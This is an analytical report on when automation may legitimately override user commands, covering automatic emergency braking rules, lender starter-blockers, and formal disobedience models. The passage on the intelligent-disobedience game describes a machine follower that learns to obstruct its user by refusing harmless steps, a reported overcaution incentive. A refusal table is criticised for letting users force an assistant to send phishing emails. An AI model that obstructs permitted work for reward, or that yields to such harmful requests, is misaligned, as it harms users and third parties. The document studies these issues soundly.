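# Legitimate and illegitimate machine overrides of user commands in vehicles and infrastructure

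## What a machine override is and how to judge one

A machine override occurs when automation blocks, changes or replaces a user's command. Cars, aircraft, trains, drones and household appliances now contain automation that can do this. Two examples from cars show how different overrides can be. In one, a driver holding a steady speed down a residential street does not notice a child stepping out between parked vehicles. The car detects the child and brakes hard, although the driver has not touched the brake pedal. In the other, a driver turns the key and the car does not start, because the lender that financed it has disabled the starter over a missed payment.

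Both drivers gave an ordinary command, and both cars did something else. Hardly anyone objects to the first car's override, but people do argue about the second's. That argument depends on whether the payment is really late, whether the contract allows the override, and who sent the order, none of which the driver can see from behind the wheel.

The braking is an on-board override, which the machine's own sensors trigger. The dead starter is a remote override, which someone outside the machine orders over a communication link. Because a remote override has a sender, an attacker can always try to impersonate that sender. Nobody sends an on-board override at the moment it acts, but it can still serve the interests of someone other than the user, since the manufacturer chose what would trigger it.

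Some systems give the user a counter-override, which is a means of cancelling the machine's override. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), an international standard for automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, any "positive action" that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator, may interrupt the braking. The current text, which the Australian Government's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces, keeps that wording. Both versions, like much of the engineering literature, use "override" for the driver's act rather than the machine's.

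Override systems also break down and lose their connections. A machine's fail state is what it does then, which may be to keep working, slow down, stop or lock. For example, the lender's device may lose its phone signal in an underground car park. A designer worried about debtors hiding their cars will want the starter to lock after a few days without a signal, while one worried about someone who needs to reach a hospital will want it to keep working. For emergency braking, the United Nations regulation requires that a system failure not endanger the safe operation of the vehicle and that a warning light alert the driver to the failure.

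### Authentic, authorised, legitimate

When people argue about remote overrides, they often confuse three questions. Is the command authentic, meaning that it comes from the sender it names and nobody has altered it on the way? Is the sender authorised to give this command to this machine now? Is this use of the override legitimate?

Suppose a bakery leases a delivery van. The lease lets the leasing company's collections office block the starter once a payment is thirty days late, and every employee of the leasing company signs orders to vans with a personal digital key. A workshop technician at the company, whose job includes reading the van's battery voltage, sends the van an order to block the starter. The order is authentic, because it came from the technician and arrived unaltered. But the technician has no permission to immobilise anything, so a well-designed system rejects the order.

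A week later the head of collections sends the same order. This time the order is authentic and the sender has permission to give it, but the bakery has paid on time. The head of collections wants to punish the baker for complaining about the company to a newspaper. The van will not start, and no check inside it would catch the abuse, because everything the van can check is in order. The company could make this abuse harder by requiring a second person's approval, or by having its accounts system confirm the debt before any order goes out. Each such step usefully turns part of the third question into part of the second. Some of the third question always remains, because a message cannot prove its sender's motive.

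Capture is the use of an override channel by someone with no right to it. The technician attempted this, and an outsider who forged an order in the company's name would be attempting it too. Abuse is the use of an override by someone who has authorised access but acts outside its purpose, as the head of collections did. Better keys and stricter permissions help against capture, but they do not stop the head of collections, who is meant to have access. Any override function carries a risk of misuse. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, which argues for machines that sometimes disobey, warns that attackers could turn the capacity to disobey against a system's own safeguards.

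Real events can be harder to judge than the example of the bakery's van. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that police in Austin, Texas, arrested a dismissed car dealership employee in 2010 and accused him of remotely disabling the ignitions and setting off the horns of more than 100 cars the dealership had sold. According to a press report quoted in Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, the dealership had closed the man's account, but he allegedly got in through a colleague's. If so, the orders passed the password check, and they passed the permission check because the colleague had permission. The case still counts as capture because the orders did not come from the colleague.

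*Woman Says Ex Used BMW's App to Stalk Her* (Tech Times, 2026), which relays a Forbes interview, describes a case that is harder to label. The woman says that her former husband opened her car's windows and boot through a phone app to which he still had access, although the car was not in his name. One could call this abuse, because he held the access, or capture, because he no longer had any right to it. The choice of label matters little. By her account, he kept the permission after the marriage that had justified it ended, and she could not get anyone to remove it.

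Some overrides are probably illegitimate even though nobody stole or misused the command channel. Examiners from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that loan servicers, the firms that collect payments, had activated starter-blocking devices in the cars of borrowers who were not behind on their loans. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* (2022) attributes this to errors in the servicers' internal systems. The commands were genuine and came from firms that had access to the devices. Nobody in the account meant any harm, and "abuse" would be a harsh word for a bookkeeping mistake, but the borrowers still could not start their cars.

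### Five questions

A legitimate override comes from a party with the right to give it, for a disclosed purpose, on adequate evidence, in proportion, and open to challenge. That definition yields five questions to put to any case:

1. Who holds the authority to override, and does it come from law, contract, consent or necessity?
2. Did whoever controls the override disclose its purpose?
3. How good is the evidence that set it off?
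4. Is the action proportionate, and does it leave people safe?
5. Can the user cancel it, challenge it and later inspect what happened?

This is a working test for comparing cases, and no regulator or standards body has issued it. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes similar rules for the reverse situation, in which people pause the automation that runs buildings, power grids and traffic signals. The rules specify who may pause a system, on what evidence and for how long, what tested safe state it falls back to, and who reviews the decision. A duty engineer who sees immediate danger can stop an algorithm for four hours. A municipal controller can stop it for seventy-two hours, but only on measured harm. One illustrative threshold is met when the share of needed electricity that a protected group goes without is at least 1.2 times everyone else's.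 A civic board can impose a hold of up to thirty days, with public notice. Longer pauses require more evidence and more people, and there is no obvious reason why a machine that overrules a person should face looser terms.

Law is the most public source of authority for an override. Congress ordered a crash-avoidance rule in 2021, and in 2024 the US road safety regulator required automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Carmakers have challenged the rule in court, and by March 2026 the Department of Transportation was preparing a proposal to give them two more years, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). Drivers did not individually agree to the rule, but they can find out who made it and why.

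Contract and consent are weaker grounds for an override. ABA Journal's *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack* describes a Texas dealership that sold cars to people who could not otherwise get credit, in exchange for permission to fit a device that could disable the car. These buyers had few alternatives, and their consent covered only missed payments. Consent is stronger when the user can withdraw it at any time without losing the machine.

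Necessity can justify an override when there is no time to ask the user. The United Nations regulation on emergency braking requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before the system brakes for a car ahead, if it can detect the risk of a collision early enough. For a pedestrian, the warning may come as late as the start of braking. The system's authority to override the user in an emergency should end when the emergency does.

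Disclosure lets a buyer decline the machine, and it lets others check later whether the machine was used for its stated purpose. The CFPB examiners could fault the loan servicers partly because contracts and disclosures had specified when the devices would operate. A stop condition that a manufacturer hides in software fails the second question, even if the manufacturer later gives a good reason for it.

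The evidence behind an override, such as a radar echo or a ledger entry, can be wrong. A false activation is an override triggered when the danger it guards against is absent. The United Nations regulation requires designs that avoid braking "where the driver would not recognise an impending collision". Presumably this means an attentive driver, since the system exists to help inattentive ones. At a UN working party in September 2025, the French representative raised the problem of false activations in emergency braking and mentioned hundreds of reports to France's market surveillance authority, according to UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). These reports don't confirm faults, but there are too many to ignore.

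Whether an override is proportionate depends on what is at stake as well as on what the machine does. A second of hard braking to avoid hitting a child is much easier to justify than taking away someone's only transport over one late instalment. Blocking the starter of a parked car is much safer than cutting an engine on a motorway, but it still does harm. Police told Carlton that the Texas owners missed work, lost pay and had to call tow trucks.

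The three parts of the last question have different time limits. A user may need to cancel an override within seconds and challenge it within hours or days. Tech Times reports that BMW says it can complete a qualifying request to remove someone's remote access within two business days of receiving the documents. But such a procedure is of little use to someone who never reaches it. The woman in the story says dealership staff told her to buy another car, while BMW says it has no record of anyone from her area contacting customer support. Inspection can wait for months, provided that someone kept a record from the start. Without a log, a driver can't tell an override from a breakdown, and even the Texas dealership at first mistook its customers' disabled cars for mechanical failures.

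An override can do well on four of these questions and badly on the fifth. Knowing which one it fails is more useful than a total score, because a forged order, a hidden purpose and a faulty sensor need different repairs.

### Danger to the user and danger to others

How much say the user should have depends partly on whom the danger threatens. Someone who knows the forecast and takes a boat out alone in rough water is risking their own life, and most people think they have the right to. The boat's safety system may warn them and ask them to confirm, but should then obey. The child in the street has not accepted any risk, and the driver cannot accept it for the child. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, letting users cancel refusals that protect only themselves.

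Accepting a risk also requires knowing about it. A driver who has not seen the lorry stopped ahead has not chosen to hit it, so braking against the driver's command serves the driver's wishes. The rule that a cancelling action must show that the driver is aware of the emergency fits this reasoning.

Taken alone, though, the principle would not let drivers cancel braking for a pedestrian. The United Nations regulation does let them, probably because the machine may be mistaken. A car that brakes hard for a shadow endangers the people in the car behind, and the driver may be the only one who can tell that it is a shadow. So the user's say should depend both on who bears the risk and on whether the user or the machine is more likely to be right about it. The regulation is stricter about switching the system off in advance. If a car allows this, it must require at least two deliberate actions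 and be impossible above 10 km/h, and the system must come back on at the next start. A driver who cancels one braking has at least shown awareness of that emergency, whereas switching the system off removes protection for people who have not yet stepped into the road.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) argues that systems must always allow user override, and points to the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts in two crashes that killed 346 people. The crashes are strong evidence that a competent crew should be able to overrule automation when it is wrong, but weaker evidence that every user should always be able to. The pilots were trained and wanted the same outcome as everyone else on board, whereas a drunk driver who insists on starting the car has doubtful judgement and puts much of the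 risk on strangers.

The lender's override does not fit on this scale, because a missed payment does not make a car more dangerous to start. Safety therefore gives the lender no grounds for refusing the borrower an emergency start, and only the contract could justify limiting the borrower's control of the car.

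## Formal models of when a machine should disobey

A car's sensors never prove that there is a child in the road. They support a probability, and an engineer has to decide beforehand how high it must be before the car brakes against the driver's command. The simplest rule compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of danger, *L* the loss that an intervention averts when the danger is real, and *C* the cost of intervening when it is not. Holding back then costs *pL* on average, and intervening costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Intervening is cheaper when

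*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If hitting the child is 1,000 times as bad as a needless jolt, *C* is 1 and *L* is 1,000. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the car should brake even when the thing ahead is almost certainly a shadow. Such a car would probably be unbearable to drive. The calculation also leaves out the danger to the car behind.

The right threshold depends on the traffic behind the car as well as the hazard ahead. Suppose that one hard braking in fifty causes a rear-end crash 500 times as bad as the jolt. This risk raises *C* by 10, to 11. Necessary braking carries the same risk, so *L* falls to 990, and the threshold rises to 11/1,001, or about 1.1%. In dense traffic, where perhaps one hard braking in five causes such a crash, the threshold is about 10%.

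Medicine and machine learning use the same rule. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit the medical version to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how likely a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients put their own weight on the harms of treatment, so a patient who minds them twice as much has twice the threshold. In machine learning, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits Elkan with the formula and uses it to decide when a program should label a case as positive.

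Applying this to overrides requires deciding whose costs to include in *C*. Suppose a lender's records suggest that a borrower has missed a payment. If the records are right, blocking the starter protects, say, $200 of the lender's money. If they are wrong, blocking it costs the lender $5 for a phone call and the borrower $150 in lost wages. A lender that counts only its own costs should block the starter once the probability of a missed payment passes 2.4%. If it counts the borrower's costs too, the threshold is 44%. The formula can be used with either set of costs, and a firm that pays little for its mistakes has little reason to check its records.

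### Asking, warning and acting

A machine can also ask the user if there is time, though a car about to hit something has time for a warning at most. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the threshold to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was intermediate, and opened the calendar when it was high.

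*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares warnings with automatic braking when the car ahead brakes sharply. A warning prevents a crash only if the computer detects the danger, detects that the driver is not reacting, and the driver then responds. With illustrative chances of 95%, 98% and 70%, the warning works about 65% of the time. Automatic braking doesn't require the driver to respond, so it works about 93% of the time. False activations are equally frequent in both designs, but a needless warning does much less damage than needless braking.

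Inagaki and Sheridan then considered a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can ignore the steering input (hard protection) or stiffen the wheel so that the driver has to push harder (soft protection). Hard protection prevents more crashes. Yet in earlier driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the simulated computer made no mistakes. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people more readily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. Soft protection is a compromise because the driver can still override the computer by pushing harder on the wheel.

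### The safety filter

The threshold rule determines whether to intervene, while a control engineering method called a safety filter also determines how far to depart from the user's command. The filter starts from the safe set, the states in which harm can still be avoided. A car one metre from a wall and heading for it at 50 km/h is already outside this set, because no braking or steering can prevent the crash. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car on a race track, which has to stay further from the edge the faster it goes.

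They divide a filter into three parts: a monitor that checks each command, a fallback that can keep the machine in the safe set, and a scheme for intervening. The crudest scheme leaves the user alone until the machine reaches the edge of the safe set and then hands full control to the fallback. A gentler one looks for the permitted command closest to the user's. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, write it for a human driver as follows:

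minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>human</sub>‖² over all available commands *u*, subject to *Q*(*x*, *u*) ≥ *γV*(*x*)

Here *x* is the state of the car, including its position and speed, and *u* is a combination of steering, throttle and brake. *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin to a crash that the car would have from now on if driven as safely as possible. *Q*(*x*, *u*) is the same margin if the car first carries out *u* for one time step. The safe set contains every state in which *V*(*x*) is zero or more. The designer picks *γ*, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

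The car carries out the command closest to the driver's that preserves at least a fraction *γ* of the current safety margin. With *γ* at 0.9 and a margin of 2 metres, the filter leaves any command that preserves at least 1.8 metres unchanged. If full throttle would leave only 1.5 metres, the filter changes the driver's input just enough to leave 1.8. The filter always permits at least one command inside the safe set, because the safest command preserves the whole margin.

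Oh and colleagues compared this filter with the last-moment kind in a racing simulator. They split 83 people into three groups, one for each filter and one that drove without help. The gentler filter intervened more often, during 30.3% of the driving time against 19.7%, but its average change to the driver's input was smaller, at 0.184 against 0.305 on their scale. Its drivers also reported a significantly stronger sense of control than those with the last-moment filter. Counting interventions is therefore a poor way to measure how much a machine overrules people. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety. Compared with unassisted driving, the gentler filter reduced how often drivers left the track but did not significantly reduce collisions with the other car.

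The mathematical guarantee holds only if the safe set is correct. Exact methods can handle about six continuous variables, but the simulator supplied 133, so the team trained a neural network to estimate the margins. A working filter also needs up-to-date estimates of the machine's state, corrective actions that the machine can perform, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the physical world.

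A larger limitation is that the designer chooses what counts as harm. A lender could add "stay inside the county" to the constraints, and the filter would enforce it the same way it enforces "do not hit anyone". Choosing the closest permitted command keeps the intervention small only relative to the constraints. If a constraint is illegitimate, overriding the user to enforce it is also illegitimate.

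### Refusing a command

A filter adjusts commands, but a machine can also refuse them outright or take over from the user. Mirsky ranks disobedience by how much autonomy it requires:

- Level 0: the machine has no autonomy and can only seem to disobey, like a factory arm that stops because its motor is faulty.
- Level 1: it supports the user's work, like a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion.
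- Level 2: it ignores or refuses a command, like a robot vacuum that will not drive on when a small animal is in its path.
- Level 3: it takes control for a while, like a surgical robot that pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding.
- Level 4: it breaks its own operating limits, like a self-driving car that speeds because a passenger is having a medical crisis.
- Level 5: it rejects its mission, like a farm-management system that switches the farm to a crop outside its brief.

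Emergency braking belongs at level 3. A starter blocked by a lender does not fit naturally on the scale, which covers the machine's own decisions and not orders from a third party. A higher level also does not mean a worse override, since many people would mind the grammar checker more than the vacuum.

Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, turn plain refusal into a game between two players, modelled on a blind person and a guide dog. The leader proposes an action, and the follower obeys or disobeys. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes again. Some actions reach the goal, some harm the leader, and the rest do neither. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal but cannot tell a harmful action from a merely harmless one. The follower can tell all three apart. The payoffs are:

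| Proposed action | Follower obeys | Follower disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Leader +1, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |
| Harmless, does not reach the goal | Leader 0, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |
| Harmful | Leader −1, follower −1 | Leader 0, follower +1 |

With a single step to play, the follower does best by disobeying harmful actions and obeying everything else. Expecting this, the leader proposes a harmless action that reaches the goal if there is one, and the leader ends with 1 and the follower with 0. If there is no such action, the leader gets 0 whatever it proposes. According to one sentence in the paper, the follower also disobeys harmless actions when a goal is within reach, but it would lose a point by doing so.

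This follower is never uncertain about whether an action is harmful. If it were, the threshold rule would have it refuse when the probability of harm exceeds one third, because blocking a harmful action instead of allowing it gains 2 points and a needless refusal loses 1. That threshold is far too high when the possible harm is hitting a child in the road, so a real machine would need payoffs that reflect how bad each outcome is.

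Over many steps, the game can fall into what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. This is a set of states in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads only to other states in the set. For example, a powered wheelchair might be in a room whose only exit is a ramp that the chair treats as too steep. The chair refuses each time the user tries the ramp, so nobody gets hurt but the user never leaves the room. In the game, the follower would keep earning a point for each such refusal indefinitely.

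Hornig and Mirsky argue that play still reaches the goal whenever a safe path exists, because the leader can keep proposing the action that reaches it, and the follower loses a point each time it refuses it. This is convincing one step from the goal but less so further away, where the leader cannot tell a harmless step from a harmful one. Suppose the leader picks at random among three actions, two of them harmful and one a harmless step towards the goal. A follower that refuses all three gains two points and loses one in every three turns on average, and can continue indefinitely. Allowing the harmless step would bring play closer to the goal, where these gains end. A machine trained on these rewards might therefore learn to obstruct its user. Penalising harm and needless refusals, with no bonus for each harmful command blocked, would remove the incentive. Letting the follower suggest another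 route would also help. The basic game does not allow this, but Mirsky includes it in a broader account of how a machine should handle a conflict with its user.

### Which refusals a user may cancel

Slavkovik and colleagues ask what should happen after a machine has refused. Their answer depends on its reason:

| Reason for refusing | May the user cancel the refusal? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
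| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

The rows on danger to the user and to the surroundings depend on who can accept the risk. They treat breaking a rule differently because they see machines as tools that extend a person's will, and a person who understands the violation can assume liability for it. In one of their examples, a passenger who needs to get to hospital forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. In another, a passenger wants the same turn to arrive sooner, and argues that the street is empty and there are no police or cameras. According to the table, the taxi should obey both passengers.

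But many manoeuvres are illegal because they endanger other people, and the table gives opposite answers for "illegal" and "unsafe". The order of checks that Slavkovik and colleagues suggest offers a way to resolve this conflict. The machine checks whether a command is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it breaks a norm, and finally whether it is efficient. If the safety check showed that the U-turn was dangerous to others, the taxi would refuse, and the passenger could not override the refusal. The "illegal" row would then cover only acts that had already passed the safety check.

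That reading is consistent, but it relies heavily on the safety check. A ban on U-turns applies even on streets that look empty, partly because people misjudge whether a street is empty, and sensors make the same mistake. If the taxi has missed a cyclist, the ban is the only remaining protection, and the passenger can cancel it.

Making the user liable does not always solve the problem either. Another of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. The table would let the user force it to send them, even though the people who lose their savings have not consented any more than a pedestrian would have. If the user has no money, accepting liability does little to compensate those victims. A better test would be whether an act imposes serious harm on someone who has not agreed to it, whatever kind of rule the act breaks.

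The row on the user's own safety also needs a qualification. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a robot guide dog that will not lead its blind owner in front of a car running a red light, and they hold that the owner should not be able to force it to. This fits the table only if the owner does not know about the car and so has not accepted the risk. The table also leaves out the possibility that the machine is mistaken. That possibility is probably why the United Nations regulation lets drivers cancel braking for a pedestrian.

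### What the models take for granted

All these models assume that the overriding machine is well informed. The threshold rule depends on a probability that someone has to estimate, and in the game, the follower sees every harm and the world never changes. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real environments change and that a faulty follower might obey a harmful command.

The models also assume that the machine serves its user or the public. Mirsky explicitly assumes "full alignment" between the machine's objectives and those of its human teammates, and recommends studying disobedience in fully cooperative settings, such as guide robots, before moving on to law enforcement. This assumption does not hold between a lender and a borrower who has fallen behind on payments, because their objectives differ.

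None of these works explains how an outsider could verify that a particular machine meets either assumption. A driver whose car slows down at the county line cannot tell from the slowdown whether the constraint protects people on the other side or the lender's collateral. To find out, someone would have to inspect the constraint, the costs behind it and a record of the sensor readings.

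## Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does well on authority and disclosure, at least where a law requires it and the terms are public. Evidence is harder, because the car has only a second or two to determine whether it is about to hit something, and usually it is not.

In 2019, the United States had nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, which killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000. Another 6,272 people died that year as pedestrians. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, cited these figures in its 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, which it expects to save at least 362 lives a year.

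### From detection to release

A car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a lorry that has broken down in its lane. Most automatic emergency braking systems would detect the lorry with a camera, a radar or both. The radar measures how far away the lorry is and how fast the gap is closing, while the camera is better at identifying the object and its lane. A road sign or a drinks can may also return a strong radar echo, so the software does not rely on a single reading. It tracks the object by matching each new reading to earlier ones, and predicts whether the object's path will cross the car's.

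The software then computes the time to collision, which the United Nations regulation defines as the distance divided by the closing speed. With the lorry 75 metres away, this time is three seconds. The formula assumes that neither vehicle changes speed, so if two cars are travelling at the same speed, it predicts no collision, even if the one in front has just started to brake hard. A practical system therefore also has to estimate how the other vehicle's speed is changing.

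When little time remains before a collision, the car warns the driver with a sound and a light. If the driver brakes too gently, the car adds force, and if the driver does nothing, the car brakes by itself. Some systems start with partial braking, which gets the driver's attention and slows the car slightly. Once a collision is imminent, the United Nations regulation requires the system to command at least 5 m/s² of braking, a little over half of what good brakes can deliver on a dry road. The car releases the brakes when it has stopped, when the danger has passed or when the driver cancels the braking.

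### The last moment to brake

The current text of the regulation, in the Australian Government's draft, uses a deceleration of 9 m/s² in defining a dry road with good grip. A car with speed *v* and deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Dividing that by *v* gives the time to collision at which it must start braking:

*v* / 2*a* = 25 / 18 ≈ 1.4 seconds

The lorry is then about 35 metres away. A driver who steers around it can wait longer before acting. Moving *d* metres sideways at an acceleration of *b* m/s² takes √(2*d*/*b*) seconds, so moving 2 metres at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds.

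This leaves half a second in which the car must already be braking to stop in time, although an alert driver could still swerve. If the driver has seen the lorry and is about to change lanes, a car that brakes at 1.4 seconds overrules the driver needlessly. But if the driver has not seen the lorry and the car waits until 0.9 seconds to brake, it hits the lorry at about 54 km/h. These figures assume that brakes and steering respond instantly, so the actual last moments to brake or swerve come earlier.

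The United Nations regulation suggests using the indicator as one way for a driver to cancel automatic emergency braking. The signal helps the car distinguish a driver who is about to swerve around a lorry from one who has not seen it.

The conflict depends on speed. A swerve takes 0.9 seconds at any speed, but a slower car can brake later. The last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve coincide at about 58 km/h. Below that speed, the car can wait until it is too late for the driver to swerve, and still stop in time. At 145 km/h, it must brake 2.2 seconds before impact. Emergency braking is therefore an easier problem in towns than on motorways, at least for cars ahead.

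Partial braking eases the conflict a little. If the car brakes at only 3 m/s² for half a second, starting 1.9 seconds before impact, it can delay full braking by about 0.2 seconds and still stop short of the lorry. If the lorry turns out to be a shadow, the car has lost only about 5 km/h.

Drivers also need time to respond to a warning. In the US tests that include a driver's braking, the pedal moves one second after the warning. The United Nations minimum is 0.8 seconds between the warning and automatic braking, so a driver who got only that minimum and took one second to respond would reach the pedal after the car had started to brake. An earlier warning would give drivers more time but would also cause more false alarms.

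### How an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Real emergencies are so rare that even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false activations. Suppose a fleet of cars encounters a million situations that could be the start of a crash, such as a car ahead turning off or a van parked on a bend, and only ten are real emergencies. If the system brakes in 99% of the emergencies and in one in 10,000 of the harmless situations, it will brake correctly about 10 times and wrongly about 100 times.

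| | Real emergencies | Harmless situations |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 10 | 999,990 |
| Times the cars brake | 9.9 | 100 |

The cars brake about 110 times, and about 100 of those are false activations. In general, if *p* is the share of situations that are real emergencies, *s* the share of emergencies that the detector catches and *f* its error rate in harmless situations, the probability that a given braking is justified is

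*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

which here is 9%. Catching every real emergency would hardly change this. Cutting the error rate to one in 100,000 would raise it to about 50%.

A car can reduce false braking by braking only when two sensors agree. If a radar and a camera each mistake one in 1,000 harmless situations for an emergency, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in a million. But the car will miss a real emergency if either sensor misses it. If each sensor catches 99% of emergencies, both catch about 98%. In practice, some errors are related because snow or heavy spray can affect both sensors at once.

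Automatic braking may still be worthwhile if it activates falsely ten times for each real emergency. At that ratio, the chance of a crash when the system brakes is about 9%, and by the threshold rule, braking makes sense if missing a real emergency is more than about ten times as bad as braking for nothing. But most drivers would experience only the false activations, and some would turn the system off. The introduction to the United Nations regulation acknowledges this danger.

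### What the US standard requires

The US standard, FMVSS 127, requires much more than the United Nations regulation. The table compares the eCFR text of *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* with the original 2020 version of the United Nations requirements for passenger cars.

| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which AEB must work for a vehicle ahead | 10 to 145 km/h | At least 10 to 60 km/h |
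| Speeds at which it must work for a pedestrian | 10 to 73 km/h | At least 20 to 60 km/h |
| Stationary car ahead, driver does not brake | No contact from up to 80 km/h | No contact from up to 40 km/h; from 60 km/h, impact at up to 35 km/h |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | No contact from up to 60 km/h, or 50 km/h if parked cars hide the pedestrian | No contact from up to 30 km/h; from 60 km/h, impact at up to 45 km/h |
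| Counter-override during braking | Not mentioned | Required |
| Off switch | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |

The US track tests go up to 100 km/h when the driver also brakes. In one series, both cars travel at 80 km/h, as little as 12 metres apart, and the front car then brakes at up to half the acceleration of gravity.

In the pedestrian tests, an adult dummy crosses the road, stands in the lane with its back to the car, or walks along the lane. A child dummy steps out from behind two parked cars. Some of the tests with the adult dummy take place in near-total darkness, first with low beams and then with high beams. According to NHTSA, 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

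The standard also includes two tests for false activations, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road workers lay across trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails either test if it adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's own braking, so it can add 2 m/s² for the steel plate and still pass.

These tests catch only crude faults. Showing with 95% confidence that a car errs less than once in 10,000 harmless situations would take about 30,000 error-free runs. The test conditions also exclude rain, fog, bridges, overhead signs and driving towards a low sun. This makes the tests repeatable but omits many of the situations in which sensors are most likely to fail.

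FMVSS 127 bans any control that switches AEB off, except in police vehicles. But carmakers may let AEB switch off when the driver selects low-range four-wheel drive or "tow mode", or when another of the car's systems would interfere with it. The standard does not require a trailer to be attached in tow mode, so some drivers will be able to turn AEB off just by selecting that mode. AEB must come back on at the next start unless the car is still in low range.

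The United Nations regulation requires carmakers to provide a counter-override, which lets the driver cancel automatic braking already under way, and to give the body that tests the car a list of the actions that trigger it. FMVSS 127 has no such requirement. In its braking tests, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on, so the tests do not show how a car responds if the driver keeps pressing it. A carmaker could therefore comply whether pressing the accelerator cancels the braking or has no effect on it.

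The United Nations approach seems better on this point. The counter-override matters more where off switches are banned, because a driver whose car keeps braking unnecessarily cannot turn the system off for the rest of the journey.

### The carmakers' objections and the deadline

Carmakers asked NHTSA to soften the standard, and NHTSA (2024) clarified some details but rejected their main requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, argued that cars cannot reliably avoid all contact. In NHTSA's tests of 2023 models, only one vehicle avoided the car ahead at every speed and in every scenario, though it failed some runs under the hardest conditions. The petitioners wanted NHTSA to permit contact at up to 10 km/h, or to let a car pass with, for example, five successes in seven runs. They also wanted permission to fit an off switch.

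NHTSA replied that the law allows it to set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology. The successful vehicle cost less than the market average, and its maker had not designed it to meet the rule. Other cars were improving quickly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, tested cars against a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share that avoided it in every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models. NHTSA refused the off switch, saying the rule already addressed the petitioners' concerns.

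Both sides have a point about repeated runs. A car on the road has only one chance to avoid hitting a pedestrian, which supports requiring it to pass every time. But that requirement also gives carmakers a reason to make their cars brake earlier and on weaker evidence, which produces more false activations, and the tests with the steel plate and the parked cars do little to discourage this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) took the dispute to a federal appeals court in January 2025.

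On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The proposal has a 60-day public comment period, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a new rule. The agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final.

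NHTSA bases the proposal on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Two years earlier, the agency had cited the technology's rapid progress as a reason to keep the 2029 deadline.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. But a car with AEB does not necessarily meet FMVSS 127. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit AEB to nearly all their light vehicles, and they have now done so, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A system satisfies that promise if it slows the car by 10 mph in a test at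 25 mph, so the car can still hit the target at 15 mph. Many current models do much better.

Poor test results support both giving carmakers more time and having a rule that forces them to improve. If NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year is right for a fleet in which every car complies, a delay that left two model years without compliant systems would lead to roughly 700 more deaths over the lifetime of those cars. The number would be lower to the extent that carmakers improve their systems anyway.

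### How many crashes AEB prevents

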